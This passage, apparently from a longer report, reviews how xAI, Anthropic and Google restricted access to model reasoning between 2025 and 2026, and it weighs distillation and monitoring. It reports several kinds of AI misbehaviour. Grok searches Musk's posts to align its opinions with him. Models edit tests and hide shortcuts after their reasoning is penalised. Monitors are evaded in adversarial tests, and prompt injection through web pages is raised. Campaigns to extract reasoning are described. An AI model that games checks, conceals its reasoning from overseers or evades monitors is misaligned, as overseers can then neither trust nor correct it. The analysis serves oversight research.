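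Releasing these traces is hard to square with Musk's concern about distillation. Grok 3 Mini was cheap, at $0.50 per million output tokens, and The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it above DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Suppose someone had put to it the 59,000 questions that the s1 researchers ran through Gemini, and it had written 5,000 tokens for each (the average is invented):

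```
59,000 × 5,000 tokens      = 295 million tokens
295 × $0.50 per million    = $147.50
```

xAI may have thought it had little to lose. In April 2025 a competitor could already collect full traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and run R1 on its own machines, so hiding Grok 3 Mini's reasoning would not have kept it from getting good training material. Readable reasoning also helped xAI to sell a new model to developers. The company kept back only the larger model's reasoning, which it may have considered more valuable, but it never explained the difference.

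### Grok 4 returns only the answer

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, after both Google and Anthropic had switched to summaries. Through the API it gave developers less than either of them. OpenRouter's *xAI*, a page from a service that resells access to many companies' models, warns that Grok 4's reasoning "is not exposed". Willison (2025), who had complained about paying for o1's hidden tokens, also listed the hidden reasoning among the new model's main characteristics.

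Developers also had less control over the reasoning. Grok 3 Mini had a setting for low or high effort, but Grok 4 always reasoned and offered no way to adjust how much. Grok 4 cost 30 times as much per output token as Grok 3 Mini, and the same as Claude Sonnet 4, which, unlike Grok 4, gave customers a summary of its reasoning.

It isn't clear whether Grok 4 offered encrypted reasoning at launch, as Gemini and Claude did. In its 2026 documentation, xAI tells developers to request it by setting `use_encrypted_content` to true in its own code library, or by adding `reasoning.encrypted_content` to the `include` list. The second method uses a newer interface, the Responses API, which became generally available in September 2025 according to xAI's *Release Notes*. The notes don't record when encrypted reasoning began. If Grok 4 lacked it in July, the model could not have continued its earlier reasoning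 after a developer's program ran a tool for it.

### Watching Grok 4 look up its owner's opinion

People who used Grok 4 in the app could still see some of its steps. Within two days of the launch, they noticed that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's view before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. To test this, Willison (2025, *Grok*) asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word.

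Grok first noted that it had no personal opinions and that a search might help with a controversial topic. It searched the web for Musk's stance, then ran this search on X, Musk's social network:

```
from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)
```

According to the displayed steps, Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and Grok was checking whether his views could guide the answer. Grok then answered "Israel".

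The behaviour varied. When another user asked Grok 4 the same question, it searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked who "one" should support, rather than who Grok supported, it wrote a long reply despite the one-word limit, with a table of arguments from both sides.

Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, although the February episode had given people an obvious reason to suspect that xAI had told Grok to follow him. In the system prompt, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison guessed that Grok turned to Musk when asked for its own opinion because it knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

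xAI largely confirmed this on 15 July. Grok, it wrote, reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

The reason for the search given in the app, as Willison saw it, was Musk's influence, which could apply to any prominent person, while xAI said the model was trying to agree with its owner. xAI could presumably read the full reasoning, where that motive may have been clearer. The app showed the steps as a few short bullet points under headings, which suggests they were a summary, although xAI doesn't seem to have said whether they were.

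The strongest evidence in the display was Grok's search. Doubts about whether a model's stated reasons are faithful don't apply to it, because the app listed a query Grok had sent and the posts it got back. Willison told the Associated Press that anyone could "watch it literally do a search on X" for Musk's views, in a story The Journal carried as *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Users would have caught this problem even if xAI had hidden all of Grok's reasoning and shown only its searches.

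### The cheaper models of late 2025

xAI did offer summaries for one of its 2025 models, Grok Code Fast 1, which it released for programming work in late August. Oracle's *New Summarized Thinking Traces for xAI Grok Code Fast 1*, a notice to customers of Oracle's cloud service, explains that the summaries arrive in `reasoning_content` while the model works. xAI had used this field for Grok 3 Mini's raw text, so the difference was as easy to miss as it had been with Claude 4. Oracle adds to the confusion in its guide, *xAI Grok Code Fast 1*, where it describes the field as containing the model's "internal logic". The notice calls the summaries new but doesn't make clear whether they were available from the start.

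The evidence is thinnest for Grok 4 Fast, which xAI released in September at the same output price as Grok 3 Mini. Willison (2025) noted that the same weights could answer with or without reasoning, depending on a setting. It is uncertain whether developers could read the reasoning. Vercel resells access to the model, and its *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* states that the chain of thought appears in the response. But Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*, which covers Grok models in general, states that responses have no `reasoning_content` field and report only the number of reasoning tokens.

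Neither page is decisive. Google's example uses Grok 4.1 Fast, the successor to Grok 4 Fast, and Google may have removed a field that xAI supplied. Vercel's answer is a general description with no sample response. xAI's release notes don't mention Grok 4 Fast.

| Model | Released in the API | Reasoning a developer could read |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | None, because it did not reason there |
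| Grok 3 Mini | April 2025 | Raw text |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | Summary, possibly added later |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | Uncertain |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | None through Google Cloud |

xAI therefore became more restrictive with its best model but didn't follow one rule for all of them. Price may have played a part, since both models known to return readable text were built to be cheap.

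### Little sign of a protest

Developers don't seem to have objected to xAI's change as they did to Google's. The clearest complaint is a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Reasoning content is missing in grok4*, which says to "just send hi" to reproduce the problem. The developer who filed it mistook a deliberate omission for a bug, as did the first developers to lose Gemini's thoughts in January. Public criticism of xAI in February and July was about political bias, and much of the evidence for that bias came from Grok's visible reasoning.

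Several things could explain why few people complained. Google had removed thoughts that people were using every day, whereas Grok 4 was a new model whose reasoning had never been available through the API. Musk had also said in February that xAI would hide some of Grok's thoughts. By July, no large American developer was offering the full reasoning of its newest model as standard, so an unhappy customer would have had to go back to an older model or switch to a Chinese one.

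## Late 2025 to December 2026: What users can still read

When Anthropic introduced summaries in May 2025, it wrote that most of Claude's reasoning was short enough to show in full. By November 2026, Anthropic was telling developers in its guide *Thinking* that what they see is "never the raw chain of thought". Claude models released since April 2026 return no reasoning text through the API unless a developer asks for a summary. Google's rules hardly changed over the same period. xAI, which had hidden all of Grok 4's reasoning from developers, began to supply summaries.

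### From "most" to "never"

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it repeated its original account, writing that it still showed most reasoning in full. But its documentation described only summaries for the Claude 4 models, and so does AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a January guide for Amazon's European cloud customers.

In the November guide, Anthropic calls the text in every thinking block a summary, with no exception for short reasoning. The guide's example is a request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary has five short lines that name a method, show three divisions and give the result. There seems to be little that a summarizer could have removed, but developers cannot check whether anything is missing.

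The new wording could mean that Anthropic now summarizes everything, or only that it no longer mentions the exception. One detail in the guide points to a real change. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models still return more detailed opening lines, while Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, "summarizes from the first token". If those opening lines are raw text, as seems likely, "never" isn't quite true of the older models, and customers using the newer ones no longer get any raw text.

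Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the obvious alternative in 2025 for developers who didn't want summaries, no longer appears in the guide's table of models.

### The empty thinking field

In early 2026, Anthropic gave developers a new setting, `display`, which let them leave out the thinking text "for faster streaming". With the value "omitted", a reply to the question about the New York call would look roughly like this (the signature is invented):

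```
"content": [
  { "type": "thinking",
    "thinking": "",
    "signature": "Hd8LqW..." },
  { "type": "text",
    "text": "Your call starts at 7 p.m. in London." }
]
```

At first developers had to choose this. Opus 4.7, which came out in April, made it the default, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Anthropic Reasoning*. Willison (2026), in *llm-anthropic 0.25*, added support for the model to his command-line tool on 16 April, along with an option for getting the summaries back. Anthropic added a third value on 1 September, so there are now three:

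| Value of `display` | Text in the thinking field | Default for |
|---|---|---|
| `summarized` | A summary | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models |
| `omitted` | None | Opus 4.7 and newer models |
| `updates` (test feature) | Short progress notes only | No model |

To get a summary from a newer model, a program has to include this in its request:

```
"thinking": {
  "type": "adaptive",
  "display": "summarized"
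}
```

"Adaptive" means Claude decides how much to think. On Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the first line also turns thinking on. Claude 5 and later models think without that line, so a developer may never have had a reason to write a thinking setting, but now needs one to read any of the thinking.

The new default was easy to miss because a program that used adaptive thinking with Opus 4.6 would have kept working when its developer switched to Opus 4.7, but the thinking text would have disappeared without an error. Opus 4.7 rejects thinking budgets, so requests from programs that still set one failed, and their developers had to look at the settings. In October the default reached Claude's Haiku line, which is tuned for fast, high-volume work. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention the omitted text in a warning about code written for the previous Haiku.

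Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving out the thinking text is that the answer starts to arrive sooner, because the server doesn't send the thinking. The customer pays for the same number of tokens either way. Leaving the text out makes sense for a product that never displays reasoning, but speed is a weaker reason for making everyone else request it.

### A summary of a note

The value added in September, "updates", is for programs that show a person what Claude is doing during a long task. Before using a tool, Claude can write a short note on what it has found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's example, a login test fails after an hour. Claude reports that the program never refreshes an expired token and says it is editing a file to fix this, but the reasoning behind the diagnosis stays hidden.

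Claude writes these notes for the user, but Anthropic summarizes them too. The user normally gets a sentence or two, but the customer pays for the full note. When the program sends the block back, Claude receives the full note.

Developers might try to get around these limits by asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer, as some Gemini users did in 2025. Anthropic warns that some models may refuse such requests, and it labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". Since 24 September it has charged for these refusals even when Claude refuses before writing anything, because it measures few false positives in this category. In its guide, Anthropic tells developers to ask for the summary instead.

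### What the encrypted copy is for

The signature carries the encrypted reasoning that Claude needs to continue after using a tool, whether the readable field contains a summary or is empty. The server ignores any text a developer adds to an empty field.

Anthropic tightened the rules for these copies in autumn 2026. Thinking blocks from Sonnet 5.5, released on 28 September, work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. If another account sends one, the server drops it and the request still succeeds. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has the same restriction. Its blocks also work only with Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, so a customer who moves a conversation from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 loses the earlier reasoning.

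These models also check that nothing before a thinking block has changed. If a program edits an earlier message and then sends back thinking that came after it, the request can fail with an error. A saved signature can be used only by certain Claude models, in the right account and with the conversation intact.

### Claude Code users find no reasoning in their logs

The most pointed complaints of 2026 came from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on a developer's computer and can read files, edit them and run commands. Many of them had been reading Claude's thinking as it worked so that they could stop it when it took a wrong approach. One had built a program that interrupted Claude whenever the word "pragmatic" appeared in its thinking and told it to make the correct fix instead.

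Early in the year, Anthropic had changed what Claude Code shows on screen. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, explained that Claude now ran longer and used more tools than at the product's launch. After complaints, he changed the existing "verbose" mode to list the files Claude had read and searched, but not show its full thinking.

In *claude-code-think*, phase3dev published unofficial workarounds and reported that summaries had also stopped appearing in Claude Code with Opus 4.7, even for users who had switched on `showThinkingSummaries`. phase3dev took no position on whether the change was deliberate. The timing fits the new default, under which Claude Code would have received empty fields unless it requested summaries in the new way.

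In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna described searching the logs that Claude Code saves to disk for the model's reasoning. He found a 600-character signature with no text, and learned from the documentation that Anthropic holds the key. A keyboard shortcut in Claude Code displayed some thinking, but this was a summary, which he compared to a picture that has lost data through compression.

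The length of the signature suggests that the hidden passage was short. If the signature's 600 characters are in the usual encoding for such data, they represent about 450 bytes, enough for roughly 100 tokens of uncompressed English. Anthropic would have shown reasoning that short in full, according to the account it gave in 2025.

McCanna worried mainly about auditing. A company that lets an agent change its software may promise customers or regulators a record of why the agent acted, and he warned that the local files can't provide one. He acknowledged that users can still log inputs, outputs and actions. Those logs matter more for many investigations because they show which file Claude deleted or which command it ran. But they don't show whether Claude deleted the file because it misread an instruction or because it followed a note in the code. Raw reasoning would help answer that, although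 Anthropic's hint experiments are a reason not to treat it as a complete account of Claude's motives.

Another critic warned that an attacker could hide instructions in a web page, and that Claude might follow them in reasoning the user can't see. Others replied that Claude Code has to run its commands on the user's machine, where they remain visible. That doesn't apply to tools that run on Anthropic's servers.

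Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered McCanna. Its staff did respond to complaints about how well Claude Code was working, and their replies showed that they could see much more than users could. In April, Cherny read five transcripts that a user had submitted. He found that Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested a setting that forces a fixed amount. Users can partly check this themselves, since the API returns no thinking block when Claude skips thinking, but they can't see what Claude thought when it does think.

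Anthropic also described a bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. Claude Code was supposed to clear old thinking once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept clearing thinking on every turn after that. Users saw Claude repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because an unrelated change to how they displayed thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. They did not explain why they had changed the display.

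It is unclear whether Developer Mode, the 2025 arrangement for getting raw reasoning through Anthropic's sales team, still exists. McCanna understood from the documentation that full thinking required an enterprise agreement. But Anthropic doesn't mention such an option in a September 2026 copy of its guide to extended thinking, and says in the November guide that no display setting returns the raw text. The company doesn't seem to have announced an end to the arrangement, and it may still make exceptions for large customers.

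### Gemini 3 and 4

Google has kept its May 2025 rule for Gemini 3 and 4, so the API still returns only the answer unless a developer requests a summary. In November 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced a new Gemini 3 setting, `thinking_level`, which controls how deeply the model thinks but doesn't change what a developer can read.

Developers using the newer of Google's two interfaces get summaries by setting `thinking_summaries` to "auto". According to a September 2026 copy of Google's guide, a summary can still be missing if the model barely reasoned or if the thought was an image.

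Google released Gemini 4 Argon through the API on 13 October 2026. Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, an Indonesian edition of the company's guide for cloud customers, lists it with two other Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Hydrogen. According to the guide, Google offers reasoning summaries for Gemini 2.5 and later models through the `include_thoughts` setting, which developers first saw in January 2025.

Some of Google's wording still suggests that customers can see more than a summary. The August English edition of Google Cloud's *Thinking* promises a view of the "full thinking process" in Agent Studio, a site where cloud customers try out prompts, but later explains that the Thoughts panel there contains a summary. The second description is more specific and probably correct.

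Someone who came across Google's sample summary in a log could easily mistake it for raw reasoning. The summary covers the task of solving x² + 4x + 4 = 0 and runs to about 300 words under the heading "My Thought Process for Solving the Quadratic Equation". It includes a mention of a gut feeling, the exclamation "Bingo!" and three ways of solving the equation, followed by a check of the result.

Google later corrected its debugging advice. In June 2025, it still told developers to analyse Gemini's reasoning process, which it had just hidden from them. By May 2026, it told them to "analyze thought summaries" to understand failures and improve prompts.

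Even the summaries have not been fully reliable. In a forum post called *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer using Gemini 3 Pro Preview reported that the summaries had suddenly stopped appearing with non-streamed replies, though they still appeared with streamed ones. The developer asked whether the API had changed. Others had asked the same when the raw thoughts disappeared.

The evidence about the Gemini app is older. Google doesn't appear to have changed what the app shows since 2025, when Kilpatrick defended its summaries in *Massive Regression*.

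### Grok returns summaries again

xAI became more open with its main models after Grok 4. By June 2026, xAI was offering summaries of Grok 4.3's reasoning. The company's documentation of 23 November offers them for Grok 4.7, and the sample request contains no special setting to turn them on.

In xAI's example, someone asks how fast a projectile launched from a 45-metre cliff at 30 metres per second is moving when it lands. The summary uses conservation of energy, works through the equation to get 42.4 metres per second, and explains why the launch angle doesn't matter. For a problem this short, the summary contains the whole method, though not any false starts the model may have made.

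Grok 4.7 also returns encrypted reasoning with every reply through the Responses API, whether or not the developer requests it. If the developer does request it, xAI doesn't store the reasoning on its own servers. Otherwise, xAI may keep a copy so that programs that ignore the encrypted field continue to work.

xAI doesn't offer raw text for Grok 4.7 in this documentation. Grok 3 Mini, with its raw traces, gave developers more in April 2025 than the company's best model does now. The documentation doesn't cover the Grok app.

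### Current practice

The API entries below come from November 2026 documentation and, for Google, also from its September guide. The companies say much less about their apps, so each app entry gives the latest available description and its date.

| Company | Model | Date of API information | Returned through the API | Shown in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | No reasoning text by default; summary on request | Short reasoning in full, the rest summarized (September 2025) |
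| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | November 2026 | Answer only by default; summary on request | Summary (2025) |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | November 2026 | Summary, apparently by default | Short steps, probably a summary (July 2025) |

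## The companies' reasons tested against later evidence

Of the three companies, only xAI said in 2025 that it obscured reasoning to prevent copying. Google argued that few people read raw thoughts, and Anthropic mentioned the length of the reasoning and "misuse". Outsiders had little evidence then to judge these reasons. By December 2026 they had new experiments on copying, the companies' own reports of it, and Google's account of a training accident. That account bears on a reason OpenAI had given for hiding o1's reasoning.

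### What a student gains from the exact text

Hiding raw reasoning protects a company only if a competitor learns more from that reasoning than from the summaries and answers the company still sells. In earlier academic experiments, such as those of Griot and colleagues, raw text had mostly worked better. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published a comparison that used one of its own recent models as the teacher.

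*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, describes the design. A model of OpenAI's top class, Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of a single student model on that work, one using the reasoning summaries that a customer would see and the other using the full reasoning. Both copies then went through light reinforcement learning and took two tests of cyber skills. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as the programs used in browsers.

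| Test | Stage | Student taught from summaries | Student taught from full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count. With only about 16,000 tokens, the order of the students trained with reinforcement learning reversed on ExploitBench. The student taught from summaries scored 18.0%, and the one taught from full reasoning scored 13.6%. This is probably because full reasoning teaches a student to work at length, which helps only if it has enough tokens to finish.

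OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning limits how much ability a copier can transfer. The figures support this but also show that summaries are useful to a copier. After reinforcement learning, the student taught from summaries reached 73% of the score of the student taught from the reasoning itself on ExploitBench, and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. Some of that may be ability the student already had, since 日本時事新聞 gives no score for a student trained on neither text. OpenAI tested only one student model, and says it will try others and vary the training.

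Two months earlier, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had come close to the opposite conclusion in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that researchers usually measure a student model right after it finishes imitating the teacher, whereas a serious competitor would then train it with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, students trained both ways did better than students trained only one way.

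Their explanation starts from what happens when a student attempts the same problem many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^k

p = 0.1%, k = 64:    6%
p = 2%,   k = 64:   73%
```

Reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the student produces. A student that succeeds once in a thousand attempts rarely produces one to reward, but raising its success rate to once in 50 would provide plenty (both figures are invented). The imitation stage therefore only has to make good solutions less rare, without making the student reliable, and an imperfect account of the teacher's reasoning may be enough for that.

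Javaheri and colleagues first tested this with open models, whose full reasoning they could use. A Llama student with three billion parameters did worse at first when trained on summaries instead of full reasoning, but reinforcement learning essentially closed the gap on the two harder mathematics tests. They found much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers, using the summaries and answers that customers receive. They had no full reasoning from Gemini for comparison. On a set of easier school problems, students trained on summaries sometimes lost more of their earlier ability.

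Both studies may be right about their own tasks. A summary of a mathematics problem can contain the whole method, as xAI's sample about the projectile does. Finding a weakness in software involves many failed attempts, and a short summary is likely to leave out how the teacher recovered from them, which a student may need to see. The models also differ greatly in size, and Javaheri and colleagues didn't test any company's most capable model. More reinforcement learning might have helped OpenAI's weaker student catch up, but the published scores show no clear trend. The gap narrowed from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro and widened from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench.

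Another proposed defense against competitors training on a model's reasoning would leave that reasoning readable. *Antidistillation Sampling* appeared in April 2025, a month before Google and Anthropic switched to summaries, and called competitors' harvesting of traces a "strategic vulnerability". It proposed altering a model's output slightly so that student models trained on it perform badly. Javaheri and colleagues tested this at three strengths. Even the weakest cut the teacher's own performance by a tenth, which they considered too large a loss for a real product. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the weakly and moderately altered text did almost as well as one trained on normal text.

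### Who was copying

Google gave the first figures on 12 February 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's abilities in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

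The same document notes that reasoning traces are "typically summarized before being delivered to users". This statement comes closer to presenting summaries as a defence against copying than anything Google's staff told developers in 2025. The document doesn't show what Google knew when it removed the raw thoughts, because it mostly covers the last months of that year.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some of DeepSeek's requests were meant to produce step-by-step reasoning for training, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. In September, OpenAI reported a similar campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which reached 16,000 requests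 from over 4,000 users in two days of July. OpenAI judged that people connected with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign.

But about four fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic described came from MiniMax, which targeted Claude's programming and tool use instead. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. Summarized reasoning offers little protection against either use, because customers must be able to read the code and grades they pay for.

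How much the copying helped is also uncertain. Anthropic writes that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it gives no measurement. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* explains why this would be hard to measure. A developer might use a GPT model to write the first training examples for a small model that turns PDFs into clean text, then use the small model to prepare far more data. It would be hard to determine how much GPT contributed to the final result.

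American companies have distilled competitors' models too. Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, which makes it easier to believe that xAI obscured Grok's thoughts to stop others from doing the same, as it said. His testimony is also a reason to doubt that hiding reasoning is enough to prevent distillation. OpenAI has never sold access to the raw reasoning of o1 or its successors, so xAI presumably learned from answers, summaries or older models that didn't reason.

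Outsiders have also sometimes recovered reasoning that the companies had hidden, as *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* and OpenAI reported in 2026.

The companies responded with stricter protection, which also affects ordinary developers. OpenAI's newer models discard their earlier reasoning if a program changes an earlier part of the conversation, for example by trimming old results to save space. According to 日本時事新聞, the model then has to redo its reasoning, which adds cost and delay and can make the answer worse. Anthropic introduced new checks in October and said they block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. A service that sends a million requests a day could still have several hundred blocked daily. Anthropic also acknowledged that some developers had to redesign their programs. OpenAI's document gives no rate for wrongly blocked requests.

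### Whether summaries serve readers

Kilpatrick's claim that summaries suit most Gemini app users has held up fairly well, because people in Bhambri and colleagues' study found summaries easier to follow than raw reasoning. But a later experiment by Palod and colleagues found little evidence that summaries help people judge answers better. Both studies used summaries of R1's reasoning, so neither tested Google's or Anthropic's.

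There is much less evidence on how accurately those summaries report the hidden text. Gemini users who called the summaries wrong couldn't check them against the original. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* compared the two and found a summary that left out doubt Claude had expressed in the hidden text, which proves that such omissions happen but not how often.

Javaheri and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. If students learn mathematics about as well from summaries and answers as from full reasoning, the summaries and answers together must preserve most of the useful steps. The researchers also noticed that Claude's summaries were the shortest and GPT-5 mini's the longest, while Gemini's contained many human-sounding expressions, like the "Bingo!" in Google's own sample. None of this is evidence that the summaries accurately convey the model's uncertainty, because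 a student can learn from a correct step even when the summarizer has removed every doubt the model had about it.

A good test would need to check for omissions as well as errors. Every sentence in the invented summary about the New York call is true, so it would pass a test that checked only for false statements, even though it leaves out all of the model's doubts and changes of mind.

Google and Anthropic could run both tests on a few thousand conversations, since they have the raw reasoning and the summaries. Neither appears to have published such results. An average score wouldn't be enough, because omissions matter most where the model was unsure or changed its approach. A summarizer could do well on routine requests and still fail on the ones a developer needs to investigate.

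Readability is in any case a reason to offer summaries, not to refuse the raw text to a developer who asks for it.

### The evidence on misuse

Anthropic's claim that summaries prevent "misuse" is harder to test because the company never defined the word. If Anthropic meant jailbreaks, the evidence was the anecdotal reports mentioned in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card in February 2025. Anthropic published nothing further on this when it introduced summaries in May.

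If Anthropic meant dangerous content, its own results were not alarming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking had broken content rules less often than its answers, and Anthropic already encrypted the passages that worried it most. Stronger evidence came from outside the company in 2026, in research on stolen traces. Its abstract, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026), reports that hidden reasoning sometimes contained hazardous information even though the model's visible answer refused the request. That is a good reason to withhold such passages, but a weak one to withhold harmless reasoning such as the working on a tax calculation.

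Summaries may have another benefit that the companies didn't mention in 2025. Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries reportedly stop models from leaking passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to services. Developers often post logs in public when they ask for help, and few would notice a password in 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

By 2026, Anthropic was arguing that copying could lead to misuse. A company that copies Claude's abilities is unlikely to copy its safeguards, so someone Claude refuses to help with a weapon could use the copy instead. Anthropic may have meant this by "misuse" in 2025, though it didn't explain the connection then.

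OpenAI's experiment lends this some support. The teacher had done only programming and defensive work, but the student that read its full reasoning was better at exploiting software than the one that read summaries. OpenAI believes that large amounts of such reasoning could teach skills beyond the original tasks, even if every task was permitted. The reported results cover only ability, not whether the student would refuse a harmful request, and a developer could train it to refuse.

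### Reasoning that nobody has trained to look good

In 2024, OpenAI gave a different kind of reason for hiding o1's reasoning from customers. It had left the text unpolished so that it could be monitored, and didn't want to show it in that state. Google and Anthropic could make the same argument.

Suppose a model has to repair a program and will be rewarded if the program passes a test. It writes in its reasoning that the repair is difficult and that it could simply edit the test, then edits it. If the developer penalises that passage, the model can avoid the penalty by repairing the program or by editing the test without writing about it. Training reinforces whichever behaviour earns more reward, and the second is often easier to learn because the model only has to leave out a sentence.

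*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anyone monitoring only the text. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

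The accident is useful evidence because it happened while Google was training a commercial model, whereas Anthropic's faithfulness study used contrived hints. Both show that a model can act on something it never mentions, but Google's case also shows that a developer's own training can make such omissions more common. But this was one run at one company, and the size of the effect could be quite different with another penalty or model.

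Google's result strongly supports leaving the reasoning alone in training. It doesn't settle who may read the reasoning, because only training changes the model. The result supports secrecy only if one also assumes that a company whose customers can read the reasoning will eventually be tempted to clean it up through training.

Showing a model's reasoning to users could plausibly push a company to polish it. Grok's visible reasoning embarrassed xAI by exposing the instruction about Musk and Trump, and a company could respond by training its model not to write such lines. DeepSeek, which published R1's reasoning, had trained that reasoning to stay in one language and included it in safety training. But Anthropic showed Claude 3.7's thinking for months and, by its own account, did not polish it. These few cases suggest that visibility creates some pressure, which a company can resist.

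Hiding raw reasoning doesn't guarantee good practice either. Google had stopped showing Gemini's raw thoughts more than a year before it published its account, and the penalty still reached the reasoning by mistake. Customers learned of it because Google chose to tell them. If another company made the same mistake and didn't disclose it, readers of its summaries would have no way to notice.

Even untrained reasoning may not remain a reliable warning. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the ability to monitor written reasoning a core research goal, but reports that models of this class could evade its monitors in adversarial tests. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try to evade them. The company found no sign of models hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.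 It also found Astra less likely overall than an earlier model to break security and safety restrictions. The reasoning is therefore still worth reading, but a company's assurance that it monitors the text would be more convincing if an independent party could check.

### Access for auditors and verified developers

A company could let an outside auditor read a sample of raw reasoning on its premises without publishing it. With a few hundred traces and their summaries, the auditor could measure how often the summaries omit doubts expressed in the reasoning, check that the number of billed tokens matches the text, and compare the training records with the company's claim that it did not shape the reasoning during training. A competitor would gain very little from this, since distillation requires large numbers of traces.

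Anthropic has already given reviewers other kinds of unpublished material. It supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions rely on evidence the public can't see. An auditor of summaries could similarly publish error rates while keeping the traces confidential.

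An audit wouldn't help a developer whose agent is going wrong today, a complaint O’Shei (2026) makes about OpenAI's new protections in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. He concedes that written reasoning isn't fully reliable, but argues that it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. If nobody can see it, the agent runs longer before someone steps in and may do something destructive in that time. He also objects that customers pay for the reasoning text.

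Developers like him need the reasoning from their own requests, and companies could give it to those whose identity they have checked. Anthropic's Developer Mode was a version of this in 2025, although the company never published the criteria. OpenAI now reviews businesses that want to resell direct access to its models before it approves them, so some customer vetting already happens. Identity checks would make access less convenient, and even a light one might discourage a programmer working alone. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access.

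A daily limit would seem to solve the copying problem, since someone debugging a prompt needs only a few dozen traces. But a limit works only if the identity check does. Suppose each account may read 50 traces a day, and a competitor wants 800,000, as many samples as DeepSeek used to train its small models:

```
 1 account:         800,000 / 50          = 16,000 days, or about 44 years
24,000 accounts:    800,000 / 1,200,000   = less than one day
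```

The second figure uses the number of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February. Anthropic also said that the copiers most often set up such accounts through programmes for education, security research and startups. These groups have the best claim to special access, so a company would have to check them more carefully than Anthropic did before it tightened its rules. Contracts with named organisations would be safer than an online form, but they would again favour large customers.

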